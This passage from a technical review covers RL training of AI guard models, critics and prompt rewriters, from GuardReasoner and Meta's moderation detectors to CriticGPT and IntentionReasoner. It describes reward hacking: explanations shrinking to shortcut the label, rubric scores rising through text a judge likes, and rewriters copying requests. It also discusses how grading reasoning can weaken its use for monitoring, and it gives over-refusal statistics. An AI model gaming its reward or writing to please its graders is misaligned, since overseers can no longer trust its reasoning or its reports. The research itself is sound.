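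The team also reports a lead of 19.27 points over the runner-up, the untrained Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which was GuardReasoner-VL's starting model. The text-only guard models scored 0 on every test with images. On text alone, GuardReasoner-VL 7B scored slightly below the original GuardReasoner 8B, with 79.9 against 81.1 on prompts and 79.4 against 81.2 on responses.

### Labels in place of preferences

None of these three guard models needed a reward model trained on human preferences, because detection datasets already contain labels to check against. RSafe and GuardReasoner-VL compare the guard model's label with the dataset's, and GuardReasoner uses the same check to decide which output is preferred in each DPO pair, so nobody has to judge which of two pieces of reasoning is better.

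People apply their judgement earlier, when they write the safety policies and label the examples. These labels are less certain than the answers to mathematics problems. The 12 annotators of the Aegis dataset agreed with one another 74% of the time, close to the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors. Other labels come partly from software. For ToxicChat, an automatic filter labelled the clearer prompts and people labelled the ambiguous or risky ones.

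Liu and colleagues asked three people to relabel examples that GuardReasoner had apparently got wrong, to see how much wrong labels mattered. With the corrected labels, F1 on prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9 for GuardReasoner 8B, from 78.0 to 81.3 for GPT-4o, and from 68.5 to 69.4 for Llama Guard 3. The annotators could see GuardReasoner's predictions and explanations, which may have influenced them. They also checked only its apparent errors, so wrong labels that matched its predictions stayed in the test. The new scores are therefore too favourable to GuardReasoner, but they suggest that a fair number of its apparent errors were mistakes in the data.

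Wrong labels are especially harmful when training focuses on hard examples. If a harmless prompt is labelled "harmful", a good guard model's correct answers will repeatedly be counted as errors. GuardReasoner gives more weight to examples with more wrong outputs, and GuardReasoner-VL keeps only those that the model got wrong all four times. Both methods probably pick up mislabelled examples along with difficult ones, and the reward then trains the model to repeat the annotators' mistakes.

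Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, tried to separate difficult examples from mislabelled ones. Their guard model labelled each example four times and got 85% of the examples right every time. They treated an example as difficult if the model got it right two or three times. This excludes examples the model got wrong three or four times, which are more likely to be mislabelled.

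### How much the reasoning helps

Sreedhar and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, used one base model, Llama 3.1 8B, to compare ways of training a guard model. Their examples came from WildGuard's data, with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The table shows average F1 on standard safety tests and on two tests with unfamiliar policies, such as a ban on tax advice or a film company's rules for graphic scenes:

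| Training | Standard tests | Unfamiliar policies |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Full reasoning, all examples | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| Full reasoning, 5,000 examples | 0.842 | 0.871 |
| One sentence of reasoning | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Full reasoning, then more training on difficult examples | 0.848 | 0.875 |

Reasoning added only about 1 point on the standard tests and about 3 points on unfamiliar policies. With a smaller base model, Gemma 3 4B, it added more on the standard tests (2.3 points) than on unfamiliar policies (0.3 points), so it is hard to say in general where reasoning helps most.

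Training on 5,000 examples with reasoning worked as well as training on the full set of about 87,000. Sreedhar and colleagues see this as a strength of reasoning models, but confirming it would require training a label-only model on the same 5,000 examples. With 500 examples, models averaged 0.746 after the usual five passes and reached 0.828 only after 50.

Reinforcement learning made their guard models worse on average. They tried GRPO with a range of learning rates, group sizes, KL penalties and penalties for different mistakes. The best run continued training a fine-tuned model on difficult examples, but average F1 still fell by 1.1%. That model improved on one test of responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around an assistant's safeguards) and got worse on the other tests. The models trained with GRPO also tended to miss more harmful content. More supervised fine-tuning on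 difficult examples raised F1 from 0.842 to 0.848, nearly as large a gain as DPO had given GuardReasoner.

A model that has already imitated a much stronger one may have little left to learn from right-or-wrong labels. This would explain why GuardReasoner gained little from DPO, while RSafe, which skipped imitation, gained a lot from GRPO. GuardReasoner-VL fits less well, since it imitated GPT-4o first and still improved. Its harder examples, image data or partial credit might explain the difference, but no experiment has tested all of these on the same base model.

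### Cutting the cost

A guard model checks every message, so even short delays add up. GuardReasoner 8B generated 260 tokens and took 36 milliseconds per query, compared with 17 tokens and 14 milliseconds for a label-only model of the same size. In Sreedhar and colleagues' tests, full reasoning increased the time per example by 171%, while one sentence of reasoning increased it by 35%. The single sentence gave the same F1 on standard tests as reasoning that averaged 15 sentences, but lost about 2 points on unfamiliar policies.

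Another guard model was trained on a mixture of examples, half with reasoning and half with only labels. A marker in the prompt tells the model which kind of output to write. Without writing out its reasoning, it scored 0.847 on the standard tests, compared with 0.832 for the model trained without reasoning. Learning from reasoning seems to improve the labels even when the model doesn't write any reasoning. On new policies, writing out the reasoning raised the mixed model's score from 0.855 to 0.868, so an operator could turn reasoning on for those and leave it off for familiar ones.

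*PSRT* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the written reasoning with a fixed sequence of vectors. A language model represents each token as a vector, and PSRT averages the vectors for the reasoning in thousands of training examples, position by position, to get between 240 and 300 vectors. Training then adjusts these vectors, but not the model, to make the correct answers more likely. In use, the program inserts the same vectors after every prompt, in place of the reasoning, and the model outputs the label immediately.

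Across seven guard models and five test sets with both harmful and harmless prompts, average F1 fell by only 0.015. Results on three kinds of jailbreak were much less even. The first model in the table is GuardReasoner itself, and the team trained the other four by supervised fine-tuning:

| Guard model | F1 with reasoning | F1 with PSRT | Jailbreaks caught with reasoning | Jailbreaks caught with PSRT |
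|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner 8B | 0.851 | 0.844 | 95.8% | 94.9% |
| Based on Qwen3 8B | 0.745 | 0.719 | 60.3% | 84.4% |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.745 | 0.701 | 72.7% | 60.6% |
| Based on GLM-4 9B | 0.733 | 0.744 | 67.1% | 69.7% |
| Based on Ministral 8B | 0.694 | 0.679 | 55.5% | 65.3% |

Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that the Qwen and Llama models differ in how well they learn. An operator would need to test PSRT on each guard model before relying on it against jailbreaks.

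The inserted vectors are the same for every prompt, so they can't contain analysis of a particular request. GuardReasoner still loses very little, which suggests that it rarely needs its written steps to reach the right label on these tests. The steps may matter more for an unfamiliar policy, which PSRT's tests didn't include. PSRT also removes the explanations that Liu and colleagues' annotators used to find mislabelled examples.

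## Rewarding a detector's reasoning as well as its verdict

If a guard model is rewarded only for its label, its reward doesn't fall when its reasoning gets worse or stops altogether. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, describe this problem in detectors they trained at Meta for three moderation tasks, using real data from the company's products. Each detector takes a policy and some content, such as a user's profile and recent posts, works through the policy step by step, then classifies whether the content breaks it.

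Good labels for these tasks are slow to produce. Policy staff first label a few hundred examples, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who together produce a few hundred labels a week. Expanding the collection to a few thousand usually takes several months and raises labelling costs at least tenfold. The team hoped reinforcement learning would need fewer labels than supervised fine-tuning.

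### Explanations that shrank

The team's simplest reward, like RSafe's, gave credit for the right label and the right format. During training, the detector's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Eventually it wrote an almost empty explanation followed by "True" or "False".

GuardReasoner did nearly as well when PSRT replaced its written steps with fixed vectors, so short reasoning isn't a fault in itself. But the Meta detector's accuracy also stopped improving early, and the team thinks the detector had found a shortcut to the label instead of learning more about the task. No program can check a step in an argument about a moderation policy the way it can run code or check a line of algebra.

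The team also had Gemini 2.5 Pro and a specialised error-detection model grade the explanations. Factual errors appeared to fall during training, mainly because the explanations got shorter and contained fewer claims. If each claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, an explanation with ten claims has a 65% chance of containing an error, and one with two claims has a 19% chance. Shortening the explanations would therefore lower the measured error rate without making the detector more reliable.

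The faults also depended on how training began. When the team applied reinforcement learning directly to a general model, the model followed instructions less well and sometimes went off topic. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand kept the reasoning orderly, but the detector then made more false claims, writing fluent arguments for the expected label that the policy didn't support.

### Confidence scores near 0 and 1

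Moderation systems often flag everything to which a detector assigns a probability of "violation" above some cutoff. One of the team's main measures is recall at 90% precision, which is the share of violations the detector catches when the cutoff is set so that 90% of the items it flags are violations.

Written reasoning makes the detector's probability scores less useful. The detector has usually stated its conclusion before it reaches the label, so the probability it assigns to the label is close to 0 or 1 even in a doubtful case. Suppose it gives a score of 0.99 to 100 posts, 80 of which break the policy, and 0.01 to all the others. No cutoff can separate the 80 violations from the 20 false alarms, so precision can't reach 90%.

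The team's remedy is to average over different lines of reasoning:

P(violation | input) = Σ_r P(violation | r, input) × P(r | input)

Here r is one line of reasoning the detector might write, and the sum runs over all of them. In practice, the program samples a few and averages their scores. If four samples for a doubtful post give 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.02, the average is about 0.75. A clear violation might still average 0.99, so a cutoff of 0.9 would now separate the two.

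On Task 2, averaging four samples raised recall at 90% precision by 0.05 compared with a single answer generated without randomness, and averaging 32 samples gave the same gain. However, a single random sample raised it by 0.03 without any averaging, the same gain as averaging eight samples. Averaging moves some scores away from the extremes, but its benefit in this test is small and uneven. Each extra sample also requires another full round of reasoning.

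A remedy that needs fewer resources is to have the detector decide twice in one output. It gives a first answer, then answers narrower questions, such as whether the content contains a web address, and then gives a final answer. On Task 3, this raised recall at 90% precision from 0.05 to 0.59.

### A four-part reward

To prevent the explanations from shrinking, Liu and colleagues added two more parts to the reward:

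reward = ¼ × accuracy + ¼ × format + ¼ × length + ¼ × rubric

The accuracy and format rewards work as before. The length reward favours outputs within a target range. For the rubric reward, a language model or a human annotator grades the reasoning against a list of criteria, such as whether it follows the instructions and applies the policy correctly. In a profile-matching task, for example, one criterion is whether the reasoning compares the two profile pictures properly.

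The table gives F1 on Task 1, with the uncertainty interval in brackets:

| Reward | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
| With length | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| With length and rubric | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

The full reward did better than the baseline with both models, but the intervals overlap, so the true gains could be much smaller than 12 or 13 points. Rewarding length alone did not improve Qwen 3's score. The scores count correct labels, so they don't establish that the explanations became more truthful.

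OpenAI had used similar scoring a year earlier to train assistants. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) broke a safety policy into true-or-false statements, such as "the response contains a short apology". A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers added a weighted sum of these estimates to an ordinary reward model's score. They labelled only 518 responses to tune the grading prompts. In human evaluations, the resulting assistant scored 97.1 on an F1 measure that combined avoiding unsafe answers with avoiding needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for an assistant trained on human safety data.

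A rubric gives the policy another score to exploit. If each part of Meta's equally weighted reward runs from 0 to 1, a correct label with no real reasoning earns 0.5 for accuracy and format, while a wrong label with a long, tidy argument earns 0.75 if the judge gives the argument full marks. In Meta's training, accuracy levelled off early while the rubric score kept rising. The team interprets this as the detector learning more about the task, although it could also have been learning to write what the judge scores highly.

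Later work on rubrics gives some reason for that suspicion. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that a model can raise its rubric score through visible effort, such as rechecking its work, without improving the answer. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a simpler failure in which judges give high marks for information that a response doesn't contain. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), adding a rubric reward helped at every weight tested, but it helped less once the weight was large enough to weaken the reward for correct answers.

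Rewarding the reasoning could also make it less useful for oversight, because a model may learn to write what a grader wants to read. OpenAI investigated this after accidentally grading the reasoning of some of its models during reinforcement learning, and concluded that the training probably hadn't made their reasoning much harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found OpenAI's evidence largely reassuring. Meta's detectors differ because the team graded their reasoning on purpose and made that grade a quarter of the reward.

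Meta's team also set the KL penalty to zero in every experiment, because the detectors performed better when they were free to diverge from the starting model. Removing the penalty is riskier when a language model acts as judge than when the reward depends only on known labels.

### Training on 61 examples

The team's strongest claim is that detectors trained only by reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched or beat detectors trained by supervised fine-tuning on tens of thousands. The reinforcement-learning sets had 661 examples for Task 1 and 200 for Task 3.

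Reinforcement learning typically added 5 to 15 percentage points to the detector's recall at 90% precision when it followed supervised training on a few thousand examples, but much less when it followed training on tens of thousands. The team suggests that a large supervised stage ties the detector to familiar patterns, leaving it little to explore during reinforcement learning.

They then looked for the most useful examples in a set of 677 from Task 1. Qwen 3 8B labelled each example six times. An example counted as easy if every label was right, as hard if every label was wrong, and as a disagreement if the labels differed. The team trained detectors on different parts of the set:

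| Training examples | Number | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.87 |
| Disagreements and easy examples | 601 | 0.86 |
| Easy examples only | 566 | 0.79 |
| Disagreements only | 61 | 0.88 |

Training on the 61 disagreements worked as well as training on the entire set. The team describes this as about 100 times the data efficiency of supervised fine-tuning. The result is consistent with GRPO, which learns from prompts where the policy's attempts earn different rewards. Finding disagreements doesn't require labels, so a company could sample from unlabelled posts and have its experts label only the disputed ones.

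The paper reports 76 hard examples, 61 disagreements and 566 easy ones, which add up to 703 instead of 677. The other counts would fit if there were 540 easy examples. The F1 scores are far above the 0.61 that Qwen 3 8B reached on Task 1 with the four-part reward, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The team says removing hard examples consistently improved performance, but F1 fell slightly, from 0.87 to 0.86, when the team removed only hard examples.

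Still, the result contrasts with the approach in GuardReasoner-VL, which kept only the examples its model got wrong every time. *BLM-Guard* (2026), a system for moderating video advertisements, selects hard examples in the same way. Meta's team suspects that such examples contain noisy rewards, which could include wrong labels. *BLM-Guard* also grades reasoning against written principles, alongside rewards for the label and format.

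Training settings had a large effect too. Increasing the batch size (the number of samples used for each update) from 128 to 1,024 raised recall at 90% precision on Task 1 from 0.18 to 0.81. Increasing the number of attempts per prompt from 8 to 64 raised the Task 1 score from 0.17 to 0.65, but the score fell to 0.55 with 128 attempts. Poor tuning could make reinforcement learning look ineffective, which may help explain why teams report such different results for guard models.

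### Better answers or more consistent ones

To see what reinforcement learning changed, the team sampled up to 32 answers per Task 2 example from the detector after supervised fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning. Accuracy with one sample rose from 0.72 to 0.82. The share of examples on which at least half of 32 samples were right rose less, from 0.77 to 0.83.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly taught the detector to choose answers it could already produce. They compared its results with the chance that at least one of several earlier samples was right, a common measure of what a model can do at its best. When a question has only two possible labels, though, even random guessing scores well on this measure, because it will almost always be right at least once in 32 tries.

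Their own figures suggest that training did somewhat more than make the detector consistent. If it had only made the detector give its most common answer every time, accuracy with one sample should have risen to about 0.77. It reached 0.82, so on some examples the most common answer must have changed from wrong to right. That change doesn't require a new ability to reason.

Researchers disagree about this in mathematics as well. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that rewarding correct answers also improves reasoning. It uses a stronger model to check the steps of a solution, because faulty steps can lead to the right answer, whereas Meta's comparison checks only the labels.

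### CriticGPT and human judgements of critiques

People can also judge a detector's reasoning, and their judgements can train a reward model. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did this with CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for bugs in code. Of these detectors, CriticGPT is the closest to RLHF in the strict sense, although it looks for bugs instead of unsafe text. It was built to help with RLHF itself, because contractors who overlook a mistake in an assistant's answer will reward the assistant for making it.

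CriticGPT reads a question and an answer, quotes the parts of the answer that seem wrong and comments on each. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only in the folder "/safedir", so it checked whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that an attacker could get around this check with a similarly named folder.

In the first step of training, contractors added a subtle mistake to code written by ChatGPT, then described it as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the mistake in at least one of three attempts, though the team didn't always enforce this requirement.

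The same contractors then ranked three AI-written critiques and their own description. Knowing what was wrong with the code made critiques easier to judge, and contractors agreed with one another much more often than they did on unmodified code. A reward model trained on these rankings and on ChatGPT comparison data then supplied the reward for training the critic with PPO. The human feedback was therefore about the critic's own output, unlike the labels used to train RSafe.

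On code with planted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The advantage was smaller for natural mistakes, which an earlier reviewer had caught in ChatGPT's code:

| Comparison on natural mistakes | First one preferred |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% |
| A person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |

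The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per example. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' lower scores mainly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliar software libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. They note that better human reviewers surely exist.

In automated tests, a critic trained only on rankings for code without planted bugs did much worse on both kinds of mistake. The team suspects that contractors disagreed about critiques of that code too often for their rankings to train a good reward model.

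The team also trained classifiers that only predicted whether someone had tampered with the code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. This suggests that a model can sometimes explain a fault that a classifier misses, though the team left the question for later work.

### Real faults and invented ones

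A longer critique is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to include a trivial complaint or a bug that doesn't exist. CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than ChatGPT, but still far more than people did. After PPO alone, it made fewer false claims than the production version of ChatGPT but was also less thorough, partly because its training used less computing power.

The team therefore added a search that lets users choose the balance. The program makes the critic quote a piece of code and comment on it, generates four versions, keeps the best two and continues from those. After four rounds there are 28 candidate critiques, and the program picks the one with the highest value of:

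reward model's score + λ × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and has two comments, and another scores 1.6 and has five. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 2.2 and 2.1, so the program picks the shorter critique. If λ is 0.2, the totals are 2.4 and 2.6, so it picks the longer one. With a higher λ, the chosen critiques report more real faults but also more invented ones. Changing λ doesn't require retraining the reward model or the critic.

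OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people working with CriticGPT balanced thoroughness against invented bugs better than the models alone. They started from CriticGPT's critique, often removed comments and occasionally added some. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs. The paper acknowledges, however, that an invented bug can mislead a reviewer into a mistake.

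CriticGPT worked to some extent outside code. The team ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a second contractor who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison slightly favors CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and its critiques may have swayed the contractors.

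Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem was correct, and they couldn't run the code. Critiques from an early version of CriticGPT made no significant difference. The team never tested whether labels made with CriticGPT's help led to a better assistant, because that would have meant running the entire RLHF process twice.

### What followed CriticGPT

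Most later research on critics does not use human comparisons. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a critic comments on a program, another model revises it, and software tests the revision. The critic's reward is based on the test result, so nobody has to rate the critique. *RefCritic* (2025) rewards a critic both for judging a solution correctly and for giving feedback that leads to a better one.

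These two skills can improve at different rates. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains a critic in two stages. On a mathematics benchmark, the first stage raised the critic's accuracy at judging whether answers were right from 66.5% to 78.7%, but raised the accuracy of the final answers only from 44.2% to 45.9%. The second stage brought final accuracy to 48.6%. A critic's feedback can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and *ReCrit* (2026) trains specifically against this on scientific questions.

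Human judgement returned in a model that checks mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first rewarded their verifier for matching the scores that experts had given to proofs:

reward = format × (1 − |predicted score − expert score|)

Each proof gets a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. If an expert scored a flawed proof 0, the verifier could receive the full reward by predicting 0, even if it missed the real flaw and invented another. Meta's label reward has the same weakness.

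The team therefore also had experts rate the verifier's analyses. These ratings trained a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Multiplying the reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. A reward for reasoning can evidently change the explanations without changing the verdicts, so Meta's F1 scores alone don't show whether its explanations improved. The 0.96 is also imperfect evidence, because it comes from the same meta-verifier that supplied part of the reward.

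OpenAI's direct successor to CriticGPT is the code reviewer in its Codex programming tools. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use. The new reviewer can search an entire collection of code and run programs. Its developers accept that it will miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a noisy tool. They want comments with a high value of:

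P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a 50% chance of being right saves 30 − 5 − 10 = 15 minutes on average. At 20%, the average saving is 12 − 5 − 16 = −9 minutes, so the reviewer should leave the comment out.

By October 2025, the reviewer was checking more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Within the company, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This is evidence that the comments are useful, but it doesn't measure their accuracy, since a programmer can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. The developers don't say whether any of the training reward came from human comparisons.

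Trębacz and colleagues keep the reviewer separate from the automated checks used to train Codex to write code. Those checks should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise false alarms, while a reviewer for people should raise few false alarms, even if it misses some mistakes. They warn that if one model did both jobs, Codex might learn to write overly cautious code to pass its review.

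## Detecting and rewriting in one model

If a guard model can explain what is wrong with a request, it needs to do little more to fix it. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *IntentionReasoner*, trained a guard model to do both. It reads a user's request before the assistant does, then either refuses it or passes on a rewritten version. Like GuardReasoner and RSafe, IntentionReasoner learned from labels, but it was also trained with a reward model that scores the answers to its rewritten requests.

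The team wanted to reduce needless refusals. On OR-Bench, a test with many harmless requests that sound dangerous, GuardReasoner 8B flagged 72% of the harmless ones. A guard model with two labels can only block a doubtful request or let it through unchanged.

### Four labels

IntentionReasoner has four labels, and the label decides what happens to the request:

| Label | Meaning | Example | Action |
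|---|---|---|---|
| Completely unharmful | No risk, clearly harmless intent | Gandalf's marital status | Rewrite for clarity, if the operator wants this |
| Borderline unharmful | Mostly harmless, slight risk of misuse or misreading | Where to find Princess Mononoke's tax records | Rewrite for clarity |
| Borderline harmful | High-risk topic or unclear intent | How to protect one's privacy and avoid tracking by the authorities | Rewrite to remove the risk |
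| Completely harmful | Clear intent to do something dangerous or illegal | A cleaner's social security number | Refuse |

The datasets that supplied these examples count the first three as harmless.

Before choosing a label, the model writes notes on a possible good intention, a possible harmful one, and what a rewrite should keep or change. One request seeks financial information about Princess Mononoke, who is the title character of an animated film and so has no tax records. The model's notes suggest that the user may want the information for research or out of curiosity, then warn about access to private data, but never mention that she is fictional. The model labels the request borderline unharmful and rewrites it to ask about her tax records or other financial data, whether there are legal ways to get them, and where to look "instead of unauthorized methods".

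The assistant now receives a longer question from someone who seems to have considered breaking the rules. It may still reply that the princess doesn't exist, but the rewritten question is more confusing and reflects the guard model's mistaken assessment that the original might be unsafe. The team counts this as a success because the assistant didn't refuse.

### Making the training data

The team gathered about 163,000 requests from six safety datasets and from BPO's prompts. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reasoning, label and rewrite for each one. The team then compared the labels with the verdicts of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, counting the two unharmful labels as safe and the two harmful labels as unsafe. They kept DeepSeek's label if it matched either guard model's verdict. In most other cases, DeepSeek received the correct label and wrote the example again.

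This check can't catch a mix-up between "borderline harmful" and "completely harmful", because both count as unsafe. Yet that distinction determines whether the user gets an answer or a refusal.

The team fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to imitate these examples. They then ran each training request through the fine-tuned model four times and used the results to pick 24,000 requests for reinforcement learning. About 7,000 had led to unsafe rewrites, and about 3,000 were completely harmful requests that the model had mislabelled. The other 14,000 were harmless requests for which one, two or three of the four rewrites had improved the assistant's answer. The team left out requests that no rewrite had improved, because too many hard examples taught the model to exploit the reward by copying the original request.

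### Five rewards

GRPO trains the model without a KL penalty. The reward is the sum of five parts, each between 0 and 1:

- **Format:** 1 if the reasoning, label and rewrite each appear once in the right form.
- **Label:** 1 for the right label and 0.5 for some near misses. Calling a completely harmful request borderline harmful earns 0.5, but the opposite mistake earns nothing, which discourages refusals.
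- **Safety:** 1 if WildGuard judges the rewrite safe. Leaving a completely harmful request unmodified also earns 1.
- **Usefulness:** a score for the answer to the rewritten request.
- **Length:** mostly a limit on the rewrite, with a smaller part that favours short answers. A request of up to 20 tokens can triple in length without penalty, while one of 200 or more can grow only by half.

For the usefulness score, a small Qwen model answers the rewritten request, and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 scores the answer. If x is the original request, x′ the rewrite, y′ the answer and r the reward model's score, then:

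usefulness = r(x, y′) for the two unharmful labels

usefulness = ½ r(x, y′) + ½ r(x′, y′) for borderline harmful requests

Completely harmful requests get a score of 0. The program then rescales the scores within each group of eight outputs so that the best gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

Scoring the answer against the original request keeps the rewrite close to what the user asked, much as Promptist's relevance term does. This protection is half as strong for borderline harmful requests, where the usefulness reward averages that score with the answer's score against the rewrite. Suppose the answer to one rewrite scores 4 against the original request and 6 against the rewrite, for an average of 5. Another rewrite changes the subject, and its answer scores 1 and 11, for an average of 6. The second rewrite gets the higher reward, although its answer is worse for the user's question.

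### What the results measure

These are averages over six tests of harmful-request detection:

| Guard model | F1 | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 64.7 | 37.1% | 7.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 74.2 | 5.6% | 20.4% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 77.9 | 6.6% | 18.4% |
| IntentionReasoner 7B, supervised training only | 93.8 | 4.7% | 4.1% |
| IntentionReasoner 7B | 99.4 | 1.2% | 0.0% |

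IntentionReasoner's large lead comes at least partly from different scoring rules. Flagging a harmless request always counts as an error for the other guard models, but for IntentionReasoner it counts only if the model labels the request completely harmful. IntentionReasoner can therefore label every harmless request borderline harmful and still have a refusal rate of zero.

The paper's definition does not make clear whether a harmful request counts as caught if the model rewrites it safely. It probably does, because F1 fell from 99.4 to 96.7 when the model rewrote only the requests it had labelled borderline harmful. If it does, a system that replaced every request with an unrelated harmless question would get a perfect score. The evaluation uses WildGuard to judge whether the rewrites are safe, as training did.

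The jailbreak test is more convincing because it uses a different judge, Llama Guard 3, and evaluates the assistant's answers. With Qwen2.5 7B as the assistant, 74.4% of attacks succeeded on average without a guard model, compared with 8.8% with GuardReasoner 8B, 5.6% with WildGuard and 0.4% with IntentionReasoner 7B. The test used only 50 harmful requests, each in five disguised forms.

Reinforcement learning didn't improve this resistance, since the supervised model also scored 0.4%. It mainly reduced refusals. On OR-Bench, the 7B model refused 12.6% of harmless requests before reinforcement learning and none afterwards. GPT-4o's average rating for the rewrites of 200 borderline requests also rose, from 8.02 to 8.51 out of 10.

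For ordinary requests, the team measured the answers themselves. Rewriting raised Qwen2.5 7B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, from 36.1% to 41.3%. But when adjusted for answer length, the rate went from 36.9% to 36.5%, so the improvement may have come from longer answers. With DeepSeek-V3 as the assistant, the adjusted rate fell from 66.3% to 62.5%. For strong assistants, Shen and colleagues recommend rewriting only borderline requests. They don't report the quality of the answers to those requests, since GPT-4o rated only the rewrites.

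Removing the length reward let outputs grow to more than 500 tokens, compared with 200 to 300 for the full system. The team didn't remove the other rewards one at a time, so it's unclear how much the preference-trained reward model contributed.

### Safer prompts for image models

An earlier system, POSI, rewrites unsafe prompts for image generators. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Prompt Optimizer for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, based it on Promptist. GPT-3.5 Turbo turned 3,390 unsafe prompts into safer ones, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model learned to imitate these rewrites, and PPO then trained it with this reward:

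R = [5 − 5 × Q(image)] + min( 0.31, S(x′, image) ) − β × log( π(x′|x) / π_SFT(x′|x) )

Q is a classifier's confidence that the image is inappropriate, and S is CLIP similarity. The safety term can reach 5, while the similarity term can't exceed 0.31. A drop of 0.012 in Q offsets a fall in similarity from 0.31 to 0.25. Promptist, by comparison, multiplied similarity by 20.

POSI also compares the image with the rewrite x′, whereas Promptist compared it with the user's prompt x. A rewrite that replaced the whole scene could therefore still get the full similarity score. Wu and colleagues chose x′ to keep training stable and because early rewrites stay close to the original prompts. Later in training, only the KL penalty discourages rewrites that depart from the user's request.

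With Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of inappropriate images fell from 49% to 38% after supervised training and to 24% after PPO. When measured with a classifier not used in training, the share fell by a similar proportion, from 25% to 13%. Combining POSI with methods that steer the image model away from unsafe content made the images match the original prompts 12% less closely on average, and the paper acknowledges that safety and fidelity conflict.

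POSI has no step for deciding whether a prompt needs changing. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (Jeon, Oh and colleagues, 2025) adds one. Its rewriter, IPR, receives the image generated from the current prompt and either keeps that image or writes a new prompt. The reward for a new prompt is the improvement in a combined score for safety and similarity to the user's original prompt. Keeping the image earns a fixed bonus, α. If α were 0.1, a rewrite expected to improve the score by 0.05 would be expected to earn less than keeping the image.

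*SPOT*, a 2026 successor, needs no training. Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *SPOT*, start from a mathematical limit. If u is the average risk of the images from a prompt and τ is the highest acceptable risk, then:

TV ≥ u − τ

Total variation (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities of any outcome under the old and new image distributions. Reducing a prompt's risk from 0.6 to 0.1 requires a TV of at least 0.5, so the images have to change a great deal. A prompt whose risk is already below τ needs no change.

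SPOT therefore uses a language model to suggest rewrites and favours those that bring the estimated risk below τ while staying close to the original prompt. A multimodal model checks the resulting image, and SPOT tries again if the image fails. For 3.6% of prompts, every attempt failed and SPOT returned the last image.

Lee and colleagues compared four rewriters, including VALOR, which *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025) introduced. VALOR looks for risks before rewriting and uses a rewrite only if it passes a second safety check. These results are for Stable Diffusion 1.5:

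| Rewriter | Inappropriate images from risky prompts | Harmless prompts left unchanged | Match between image and text for harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 100% | 33.42 |
| POSI | 16% | 25.9% | 28.49 |
| IPR | 8% | 54.9% | 30.10 |
| VALOR | 16% | 92.4% | 33.28 |
| SPOT | 4% | 97.7% | 33.36 |

POSI changed about three-quarters of the harmless prompts, and their images matched the text less well. SPOT was safer and changed very few of them, so rewriting more prompts doesn't necessarily improve safety. But the harmless prompts were ordinary COCO captions, which are much easier to recognise as harmless than harmless requests that sound dangerous.

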